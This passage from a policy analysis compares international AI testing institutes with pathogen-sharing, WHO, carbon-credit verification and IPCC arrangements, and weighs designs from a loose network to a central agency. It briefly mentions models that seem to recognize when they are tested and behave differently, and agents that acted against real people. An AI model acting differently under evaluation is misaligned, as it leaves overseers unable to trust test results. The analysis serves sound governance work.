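A government that keeps AI models from foreign testers, as the United States briefly did in 2026, is using similar leverage. Its position is stronger in one way, because a closed model exists only where its developer puts it, whereas scientists could get related H5N1 viruses from other countries. Negotiators could offer Indonesia the vaccines it wanted in return, but a government that withholds a model for security reasons may want nothing its partners can supply, except perhaps proof that they can keep information secret.

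Under the 2011 bargain, countries shared more willingly once they knew what they would get in return. Contracts set those terms before an emergency, when a vaccine maker would have had other customers waiting. An AI institute could similarly agree in advance that a developer and its home government will see its findings first, and that countries without an institute will get any urgent warning.

### The pathogen-sharing talks in 2026

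The flu framework doesn't cover other diseases, and it left open what companies owe when they use only a virus's genetic sequence. Governments are now trying to close both gaps. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left its rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. They can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it.

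*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals under consideration in July. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, the country that finds a pathogen would keep control of the samples and raw data. Others would get access through national and regional institutions coordinated by WHO, without everything having to be sent to a central store. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several routes to access. Both models would include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, binding contracts and a permanent identifier that follows each sample and its genetic data.

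The two sides disagree about when obligations should begin and how tightly the source country should control access, but neither is asking for a single world laboratory. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the start. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that strict terms for everyone, even at the earliest stage of research, could slow science and lead companies to avoid the system.

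The September round of negotiations ended without consensus, and governments were still discussing whether to exclude flu viruses from the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the November round, members repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

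James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International thinks the negotiators are relying on the wrong kind of leverage. Companies can often get a pathogen from another source, and it is hard to prove which sample they used. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he proposes that governments enforce benefit-sharing when a manufacturer seeks authorization to sell a product, because that is when the manufacturer needs their cooperation. The argument carries over to AI, where Europe already uses access to its market as leverage. However, a company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it, while a vaccine is of little use to its maker until regulators authorize it.

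### What happened when the United States left WHO

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest donor, and other countries reduced their contributions too. WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. An internal document seen by Reuters put the staff loss at 2,371 of 9,401, about a quarter.

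WHO has survived America's withdrawal, and much of its work doesn't depend on one member. The flu network kept running during the notice period, and American government scientists still joined its vaccine meeting remotely in February 2025. But nobody has quickly replaced the American funding. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林 could find no record of any payment. China now pays the most in membership dues, though its voluntary donations were still low in 2025 (The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026)).

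Having separate health organizations limited the damage somewhat. The United States has said it will release $600 million to Gavi for 2025 and 2026, so it could still pay for vaccines despite its conflict with the central body. It could also choose which organizations to support, which fits Drezner's view that overlap gives powerful states more options. In September it proposed ending its funding for the Pan American Health Organization (Samantaroy, 2026, *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*).

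The separate funds weren't safe either, because they depend on many of the same donors. The Global Fund raised $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). Dividing the work among several organizations protects it from a donor's quarrel with one of them, but not from a general cut in aid.

A US withdrawal would probably harm a world AI testing body more than it harmed WHO. WHO lost money and expertise, but it could still monitor disease in every other country. The AI body could lose access to most of the leading closed models, and extra contributions from Europe or Japan would not restore that access. Separate institutes would lose the same access if the US government objected to all of them, but they would keep their staff, software and budgets, and could still test open-weight models and models from other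 countries.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Frontier AI has very few developers. Medicines regulators deal with thousands of manufacturers, and almost every country has flu viruses to share, so if one refuses to cooperate, the others can partly fill the gap. If one of the leading AI companies refuses, the institutes may lose a large part of what they exist to test. The small number is also an advantage, because an agreement with four or five companies would cover most of the frontier, while ICH's guidelines have to suit a whole industry.

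AI products also change much faster than medicines. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so a good review in one country remains useful in another for years. A developer may replace its best model within a few months. Even the 90-day target for using a WHO review, which is fast for medicines, could mean that a second government finishes reviewing a model just as its successor comes out. Health regulators had time to build trust in each other one product at a time, but AI institutes will have to base their trust more on a partner's methods and people, since any particular result will soon be out of date.

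The comparison with global health is weakest on measurement. Two competent laboratories that sequence the same virus should get nearly the same answer, and regulators know a great deal about how to judge a clinical trial. AI institutes don't yet have that consistency or knowledge. The Singaporean and Korean institutes, for example, got different scores for the same model. Accepting a partner's score without its logs would therefore be riskier than accepting a partner's factory inspection. Some recent models also seem to recognize when they are being tested, which a virus can't do.

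## Lessons from climate governance

Climate policy has no equivalent of WHO. Nearly every country belongs to the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC, but groups of large economies, the World Bank, the parties to the ozone treaty and individual American states have all made climate rules or paid for climate projects independently of it. Governments did centralize two tasks. They put private inspectors of carbon credits under one supervisory board and gave one panel the job of summarizing the science.

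### Why no single climate body emerged

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) expected the loose set of climate institutions to last and attempts to build a comprehensive one to fail. An earlier draft with the same title (Keohane and Victor, 2010) gives three reasons.

One lesson is that climate change is several problems. Cutting emissions costs each country money but benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight poses the opposite problem, because one country might do it alone and the others would need a way to stop it. Rules that suit one of these problems are of little use for the other.

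Governments also wanted different things, and many thought a single regime wasn't worth the concessions it would require. Finally, they acted at different times. The European Union built its own laws around the binding targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. By the time other countries were ready to act, the EU had little wish to start again.

Keohane and Victor saw two advantages in having many separate climate agreements. Countries could join the ones they found acceptable, and when nobody knew which policy would work, governments could try several and keep the best. A central regime is a monopoly and hard to repair or avoid. Kazakhstan spent over a decade trying to join the group of countries with Kyoto targets so that it could trade emissions, but the other members wouldn't let it in. The UNFCCC went for years without formal voting rules because adopting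 them required unanimous consent, which oil exporters refused to give.

"The Regime Complex for Climate Change" (Keohane and Victor, 2011) argues that a loose set of institutions could work better than any central one governments would realistically accept. It doesn't claim that a loose set would beat the best imaginable central institution. A loose set would fail if its institutions blocked each other, or if countries kept choosing the ones with the weakest rules until those rules prevailed. The climate institutions of the time scored badly on the paper's own six criteria.

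### How the forecast turned out

Keohane and Victor also doubted that emissions would fall fast enough to limit warming to 2°C. So far they have been right about both the institutions and the emissions. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C on their current path. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies and finds that collective action has stalled for five years.

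The outlook was worse in 2015, when the UN programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the agreement and how much from cheap solar panels, or whether a stricter central treaty would have kept enough members to do better.

The climate record is mainly relevant to AI agreements that limit risk, where each country gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, as with fishing. It offers little evidence on whether separate institutes can measure well together. The history of carbon credits is a closer parallel to testing.

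### How the Clean Development Mechanism checked carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. The scheme, called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), eventually registered nearly 8,000 projects. A typical one went through these steps:

1. The project's developer described it using a method that the CDM's Executive Board had approved. The developer estimated the baseline, meaning the emissions there would have been without the project, and argued that the project was "additional": it wouldn't have gone ahead without income from credits.
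2. The developer picked a verifier from the Board's list of accredited companies and paid it to check the plan.
3. The host country's government gave its approval.
4. The Board registered the project, asked for changes or turned it down.
5. Once the project was running, the developer measured its emissions and kept records.
6. The developer paid a verifier again to check those records. For large projects this normally had to be a different company.
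7. The Board issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide saved, and the developer could sell it.

Suppose a wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and replaces coal power that would have emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The developer gets

100,000 × 0.9 = 90,000 credits

and the buyers may emit 90,000 tonnes more than their targets would otherwise allow. If the credits paid for the wind farm, the two amounts cancel out. If the developer would have built it anyway, the credits bought no cut at all, and world emissions are 90,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the trade. A verifier can read the farm's electricity meter, but no instrument shows what the developer would have done without the money.

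### How many of the credits were real

The studies that Keohane and Victor cite suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits, or more, didn't represent real cuts in emissions. At that rate, buyers of a million credits could emit an extra million tonnes while the sellers cut only about 333,000.

The most thorough review, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), examined the main types of project for the European Commission and rated how likely their emissions cuts were to be additional and not overstated. The likelihood was low for 85% of projects (a figure also reported in Agence Europe's *Commission study says clean development mechanism is ineffective*) and for 73% of the potential credit supply from 2013 to 2020. It was high for only 2% of projects. INFRAS's *Clean Development Mechanism*, from one of the firms behind the review, states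 that about eight in ten projects, especially wind and hydroelectric plants, would most probably have gone ahead anyway.

These are expert judgements about types of project, so they don't prove that any particular wind farm was a fraud. Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique helpful overzealous and under fire itself* is a partly critical reply. But even a much more favourable estimate would leave a great many worthless credits.

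The Executive Board wrote detailed rules, accredited the verifiers and inspected their work, and between 2008 and 2010 it suspended several of the largest, including Det Norske Veritas and SGS. But developers still hired the verifiers, so a verifier that turned down too many projects could expect them to go elsewhere. The researchers in Gujarat ended this arrangement by assigning and paying the auditors themselves.

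The conflict of interest can't explain all of the mechanism's shortcomings. Öko-Institut's *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* traces many of them to crediting itself, since it is very uncertain whether a project is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the credits, and developers know more about their own plans than any regulator does. Even an honest verifier would have had to guess whether a project qualified. Accurate measurements could also mislead. Some refrigerant factories appear to have produced more of a waste gas, HFC-23, while they could earn credits for destroying it, and verifiers correctly confirmed how much was destroyed.

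Keohane and Victor blamed the monopoly. Decisions were so political that the Board struggled to fix known faults, and it faced more pressure to issue extra credits than to improve their quality. They wanted competing sets of rules, with buyers liable for the quality of the credits they bought. Private carbon markets have since tried competing rules, but mostly without buyer liability, and developers there still hire their own verifiers. Thales West and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a sample of forest-protection projects would deliver only about 6% of the emissions cuts they were expected to sell.

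Bad carbon credits got through both under a single rulebook and under several. A world AI body that wrote the rules and accredited private testing companies, but let developers choose and pay their own testers, would repeat the weakest feature of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Today's institutes avoid part of this problem because governments fund them. As private companies take on more of the testing, who gives them models to test and pays them will matter more than whether a national or an international body accredits them.

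### A central summary of separate research

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research rather than doing its own. Every five to seven years, scientists, most of them unpaid, write its three main reports, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and had to respond to about 78,000 comments on their drafts.

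In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Governments must approve the summary line by line, but they can't rewrite the underlying chapters. This gives the summary unusual authority, because a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved.

It also gives every government a way to delay the work. Countries have been arguing since 2024 about when to publish the next three reports. Many want all of them before the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the second and third afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Supporters of a later date think the faster schedule gives authors too little time and makes the science fit a political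 calendar. Governments had settled the schedule for the two previous rounds of reports "with little difficulty", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

In October 2026, an IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa became the sixth in a row to end without a schedule for the panel's reports. Delegates also failed to agree on a budget, and scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the money and the delays (Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Delegates did narrow the schedule to four options, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. In all four, the physical science report appears by May 2028. The dispute is over when to publish the other two reports, which deal more directly with what governments should do. In the slowest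 option, the report on cutting emissions would be out in July 2029.

At an online session on 4 December, the IPCC approved a budget for 2027 but put off the AR7 schedule until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. Varadhan (2026) points out in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* that countries might have to plan their next steps without a consensus on matters such as how much warming could be reversed.

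Meanwhile, the research continues because laboratories don't need the panel's permission to publish. If one institution had done both the research and the summary, a budget dispute like this one could have stopped both.

### Many climate models, one experiment

Much of what the IPCC summarizes comes from computer models of the climate, which several dozen groups around the world have built. Since 1995 the World Climate Research Programme has organized them in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Every group runs the same core experiments on its own model. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, so that it doubles in about 70 years:

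1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0

In another experiment, carbon dioxide quadruples overnight, an unrealistic change that makes each model's response easy to see. The groups store their output in a common format, and anyone can download and compare the results.

The comparison is most valuable when the models disagree. In the project's sixth round, the models' estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC's authors didn't simply average them. They also used measured warming, evidence from ancient climates and the physics of clouds, and in 2021 they settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If the world had paid for just one big climate model, it might have been the one that gave 5.6, and scientists would have had much less reason to suspect it. (The models do share code and ideas, so their errors are correlated, and thirty of them are worth far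 fewer than thirty independent opinions.)

An institute's test set-up, including its software, prompts and computing limits, corresponds to a climate model, and the AI model under test corresponds to the climate. The Network's joint exercises are therefore small intercomparisons. The study by Singapore and South Korea most closely resembles the climate project, though it involved only two institutes. In a closer equivalent, every institute with enough staff would run a fixed set of core experiments on each major AI model, add any other tests it chose, and store the logs where the other institutes could read them.

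Climate modellers can start a model in 1850 and check whether it reproduces the warming that followed. AI testers have no comparable record of a model's true capabilities. Two partial substitutes could help: planting known flaws in a model to see whether the tests find them, and comparing old test results with what a year of public use has revealed.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI already has something like an IPCC report, the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared review of the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024. Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. About a hundred experts contribute.

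| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Own research or tests | None | None |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Governments' role | They approve the summary line by line | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the writers decide |
| Pace | Main reports every five to seven years | Roughly yearly, with updates |
| Shared experiments behind it | Model intercomparison projects | Only the Network's few joint exercises |
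| Access to the evidence | Mostly published research and open data | Published research, plus what developers and institutes choose to release |

The AI report is much quicker to produce because its writers decide the final text, and one unhappy government can't delay a sentence for days. But no government has endorsed the wording, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of some professors.

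The report's larger weakness is the evidence it draws on. IPCC authors can compare dozens of runs of the same experiment, while Bengio's team has to compare test results that different people produced with different methods, often developers reporting on their own products. The report also lost a source when the American centre stopped publishing its research. Better drafting can't make up for this, but more joint experiments could, and so could an agreement among the institutes to show the report's writers, in confidence, results that the institutes can't publish.

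The evidence on AI is no longer summarized in one place, because the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. Two assessments that reached the same view from different evidence would be useful, but two panels reading the same few company reports would mostly duplicate each other's work.

### How rival carbon accounts slowly merged

Cutting or trading emissions requires measuring them, and for a long time there were many ways to do it. *Order out of Chaos* (Green, 2013) examines the spread of private standards for measuring and managing greenhouse gases alongside the official ones. Two non-profit organizations published the best-known private standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, in 2001. It separately counts a company's own emissions, those from generating the electricity it buys, and those of its suppliers and customers. ISO published its own standard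 in 2006.

Rules on what companies should tell investors multiplied too, and firms ended up filling in several overlapping questionnaires a year. In 2021 the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most of the world set up an International Sustainability Standards Board, which absorbed several of the rival schemes and issued a common climate standard in 2023. Under that standard, companies count emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. In September 2025, 24 years after the first of their standards appeared, the Protocol's owners and ISO agreed to combine them into a joint set. Drafting it will take years more.

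These mergers happened without an order from any authority. Investors wanted comparable figures, companies were tired of the paperwork, and one method was already so common that it was the obvious choice, as Inspect has become for AI testers. The merging has gone furthest on how to count, while governments still differ on who must report and why. The EU has its own standards, which require companies to report their effect on the world as well as the world's effect on their profits, but it later reduced the number of companies covered. The US securities regulator adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later.

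The Greenhouse Gas Protocol also has a sensible way to handle an unresolved disagreement over how to measure emissions from electricity. Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and buys wind farm certificates to match. Its electricity caused 4,000 tonnes of emissions by the grid average and none by its contracts. Since 2015, the Protocol has required companies in this position to report both figures and label each one. AI institutes could likewise report both a score from a standard prompt and a score after their best efforts at elicitation, without spending time trying to agree on which is correct.

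### When the United States walked out

On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration announced that it was leaving 66 international organizations, which it called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". They included the IPCC and the UNFCCC (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026)). The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January and is due to leave the UNFCCC in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

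The effect on emissions already shows in projections of warming. The UN Environment Programme's estimate of warming if countries keep their pledges rose by about 0.1°C in a year. Borenstein reports that the programme attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. The effect on the science has been milder. IPCC authors can still read every paper an American publishes, and in 2025 a group of American universities organized to nominate authors without their government's help.

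American professors can take part in the IPCC from their universities because they have the same published data as everyone else. But an American engineer who wanted to help a foreign institute test an unreleased AI model would need their employer's consent, and perhaps the US government's.

### The climate doesn't study for the test

The climate project can publish its experimental protocols years ahead because publication doesn't change how the atmosphere behaves. Institutes running a common AI experiment would have to keep its tasks out of later models' training data, so outsiders couldn't check the work as freely as they can check a climate model.

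Climate models and AI evaluations also err in different ways. Some climate models run too hot and others too cold, so the average of many is often closer to observations than almost any single model. In capability evaluations, elicitation mistakes nearly all lower an AI model's score, so the highest score is a better guide than the average. It's harder to say which score is the better guide for propensities, since a set-up can provoke bad behaviour as well as hide it.

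A round of climate intercomparison takes six or seven years from design to published results, which is far too long for AI testing. The institutes could reuse only the routine parts of the method, such as fixed core tasks, a common log format and a standing archive, and they would have to agree on those before a model arrived for testing.

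## Designs between separate institutes and a single world body

Health and climate policy both ended up with a mix of central and separate bodies, and most plans for AI testing also fall between the extremes. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to assess the advantages and disadvantages of a more centralised arrangement. The paper predates the first government AI evaluation institute and covers AI governance as a whole, from driverless cars to autonomous weapons.

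### Six considerations from the history of treaties

Political power and efficiency are two arguments for centralization. The World Trade Organization's rules are so powerful that drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental agreements have no central body and sometimes work against each other. For years the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Poorer countries and campaign groups also struggle to take part in all the environmental agreements, because there are hundreds of them and many have their own meetings and reports.

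Central bodies are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the round of talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Once a central body exists, lobbyists have a single target, and a failure affects everyone. Cihon and colleagues call this brittleness, though they think good design, such as rules that expire unless governments renew them, can reduce it.

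Central bodies also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators kept the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement weak so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined but has since withdrawn twice.

Forum shopping and policy coordination could each support either separate institutes or a single body. Rich countries got the intellectual property rules they wanted by moving negotiations to trade talks, but campaigners against landmines also changed forums and won a treaty banning the weapons. On coordination, many separate trade agreements eventually merged into the World Trade Organization without anyone planning it at the start, but this took decades.

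Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could do better than separate ones, but a badly designed body that governments couldn't get rid of might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They say that until governments know which they would get, they should monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own initiative.

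Testing models is a much narrower job than governing all of AI, so a coherent central body is easier to imagine. The Network does fairly well on the first two of the three things to monitor. Its members haven't openly disagreed about basic methods, and they have run several tests together. It does worse on the third, filling gaps. It had no common guidance on agentic tests when UK AISI's agents began acting against real people, and no member regularly sees Chinese models before release. A reform should probably aim at those gaps, since conflict between the institutes is so far a minor problem.

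### Reforms that keep the institutes separate

*International AI Institutions*, from the Institute for Law and AI, reviews 49 proposals for new bodies. For testing, the important details of a proposal are who runs the tests, who sees the results, who acts on them and what happens when a member leaves.

In the present Network, each institute handles its own tests and results, and the developer decides on release unless a law such as the EU's gives a regulator a role in that decision. A member that left would lose access to the meetings and joint exercises, and the others would continue without it. The United States can do more damage while remaining a member than such a departure would, as its September request showed.

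A stronger network would add a permanent secretariat and reserved access. Developers would promise to give every new frontier model to two institutes, one at home and one abroad, and the secretariat would choose the foreign one by rotation or by lot. Both institutes would see everything, and other members would get a summary when the model came out. Developers and governments would still decide what to do. If a small member left, its turn would pass to the next member. Trager, Harack and colleagues note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that a secretariat independent of the members seems to make an international organization more credible and effective. The Network's coordinator, the British government, has its own interest in who gets access.

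Reserved access would stop developers from choosing their foreign testers, as the reform in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their pollution auditors. But developers' promise to give this access would still be voluntary, and the White House could ask them to break it.

Under mutual recognition, one institute tests a model and other governments accept its result instead of running their own test. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the institutes recognize each other's work. The International Electrotechnical Commission already runs such a system for electrical goods. Its testing bodies review one another, and countries are not allowed to repeat a test, which stops them from using extra tests to keep out foreign products. An AI version would need the first institute to share its logs as well as its score. Each government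 would decide for itself how much risk to accept. If a member left, the others would have to resume testing, and they might no longer have the staff to do it.

Mutual recognition could make forum shopping much more attractive to developers. At present, a favorable report from a lenient institute counts for little elsewhere, but under mutual recognition it would count everywhere. In the earlier example of three institutes, the developer would take its model to the one that catches 40% of serious flaws, and every government would rely on that result. A ban on repeat testing would also remove the benefit of a second opinion, reducing the chance of catching a flaw from 80.5% to 70% at the miss rates used earlier. Recognition therefore needs a way to assign the tester, and it seems safer for routine tests than for tests of the most dangerous abilities.

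Recognizing test results is different from recognizing certificates or rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how well countries can recognize one another's AI certification, partly from the membership lists of international accreditation bodies. Accreditation can show that a laboratory follows proper procedures, but not that its staff can draw a dangerous ability out of a new model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition of governance rules, with regular reviews. That would be harder, because governments would have to accept each other's judgement about risk. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) makes a more modest proposal for a common machine-readable way of describing an AI system's risks, to be used alongside national laws. Sharing one record might let regulators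 avoid some duplicate assessments without having to agree on how to respond to the risks.

Governments could also give each risk a lead institute. Britain might lead on hacking, Singapore on languages and the United States on nuclear questions that require state secrets. The lead would test every new model for that risk and see the full results. The other members would get its conclusions, and each government would decide how to act on them. If the lead left or lost access to new models, nobody would cover that risk, so each lead would need a deputy that ran some of the tests itself. The arrangement might also fail politically, because the White House justified its September request on cybersecurity grounds and is unlikely to accept a foreign lead on that subject.

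### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work in four steps:

1. The organization agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country licenses its frontier models, the companies that train them and its large data centres.
3. The organization checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
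4. Other countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The idea comes mainly from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. It can't ground a plane, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short.

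The company or an outside evaluator would test each model under the national regulator's supervision. The regulator would see the results and decide on the licence. The international organization would mostly monitor the regulator, although it could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff. This division is deliberate, because international inspectors inside the leading laboratories would learn how to train advanced models, and some of that knowledge would probably leak to rival countries.

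A country that left would lose access to its partners' markets. If every member had to write the trade restrictions into law to be certified, the penalty would apply automatically unless governments acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that if a key country left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

Certification would show whether a government supervises its developers, which the present Network can't do. It wouldn't show whether a particular test result was right, because a conscientious regulator can still miss a flaw. Certification also suits aviation better than AI, because a country can manage without one foreign airline, but if it shut out American AI, it would lose most of the leading closed models. And the United States doesn't yet have a frontier AI regulator to certify, since the bills to create one haven't passed.

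### An agency modelled on the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't secretly making weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an International AI Agency could grow out of the Network. The institutes would first run their own evaluations and develop their cooperation. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

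In one design, governments would regulate their own companies and an international agency would check on the governments. A more centralized version would send international inspectors to the developers and refer violations to the UN Security Council. The Council's members, rather than the inspectors, would decide how to respond, and any of five countries, including the United States and China, could veto the decision.

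To make membership attractive, Belfield proposes selling the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards, so a country that left would lose its supply. North Korea's exit from the equivalent nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suggests that such penalties have limits. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

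The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms made that untrue. Chinese developers are only months behind the closed frontier models despite American restrictions on chip exports, so the threat of losing chips may be weaker than he hoped. Fixed computing thresholds are another difficulty. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations as an example of the point at which a model might need a licence, but a year later Belfield described 10²⁶, a hundred times more, as the emerging standard.

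A larger flaw in the nuclear comparison is that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare, as Trager and colleagues point out. An AI agency designed the same way would inspect every country except those with the most dangerous models.

### The case for a central authority

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an AI body similar to the IAEA. Supporters of such a body argue that because people can use a model far from where its developer trained it, strict testing in one country gives little protection against a careless developer in another. Competition makes this worse, because no company or government wants to be the first to accept the disadvantages of being more cautious. On this view, that competition could continue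 even if every separate institute did excellent work.

Advocates also think the job is manageable. Belfield estimates that governments would have to watch only five to ten companies. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres full of specialized chips, and many steps in making those chips each depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods on the main international control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

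Fairness is another argument for a world body. Most countries will never have an institute that can test a frontier model, but a world body could share its findings with them and give them a vote. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warns that scattered initiatives leave the benefits of AI unequally distributed and produce incompatible rules that erode trust. It calls for the UN's new dialogue on AI to turn these initiatives into a coherent whole.

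The argument about competition is the strongest of these, but it mainly supports setting common limits on what developers may do, and no such limits exist yet. If governments agreed on some, they would need someone to check compliance, and few would trust an American or Chinese institute to judge its own country's companies. An international inspector would then be much more useful than it would be today.

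Even a central authority with the legal right to inspect everything might get misleadingly good test results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't stop the model from behaving differently when it detects a test.

### The case for a distributed network

Kerry and colleagues think consolidation is premature because nobody knows which abilities or risks the next models will bring. They think governments should try several approaches and keep those that work. Small groups of like-minded countries can also move quickly. The G7 countries started a process on generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out and had a code of conduct for developers by the end of 2023, when a larger or more central body might still have been negotiating its mandate. Another 49 governments later backed the effort,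 and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, worked out how companies would report on their compliance.

Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body. Data can take many routes, so a failure at one point doesn't stop the traffic. Some duplication among AI bodies is similarly useful because if one fails or gets stuck in a political dispute, others can continue. They acknowledge that the internet also spread harmful information and that security and privacy protections had to be added later.

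The history of the institutes partly supports Kerry and colleagues, since UK AISI kept publishing when the American centre stopped. But the comparison with the internet fails because institutes can only get access to an unreleased model through its developer, so having ten institutes instead of two wouldn't have helped when the White House intervened in September. Most of the successes that Kerry and colleagues describe are also principles and codes, which countries can copy easily, while building a team that can test a dangerous model takes years.

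### Which functions should be international

International cooperation takes substantial resources, so governments need to choose where to use it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine policy areas using four questions: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving, whether countries differ widely in their ability to govern, and whether national systems need to work together.

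They found strong benefits from cooperation on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that sell computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, bias mitigation and chip distribution. The finding on chip distribution is a difficulty for Belfield, whose agency relies on an international agreement about chips to keep countries in.

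All four questions favour making testing international. A flaw in one model can harm people in many countries, a developer can favour a lenient tester, few governments have skilled teams, and results are more useful if others can compare them. But shared logs and joint exercises already make testing partly international without a central body, so the four questions don't settle who should run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists much the same reasons to cooperate, along with drawbacks that include lost sovereignty, fewer policy experiments and long negotiations. Long negotiations may be the worst of these because models change quickly.

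### Whether a body could work without China or the United States

China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023 but not the one in Seoul that led to the Network. It prefers to work through the UN, where governments make the decisions, while the United States has favoured arrangements that include companies and other private groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart by August.

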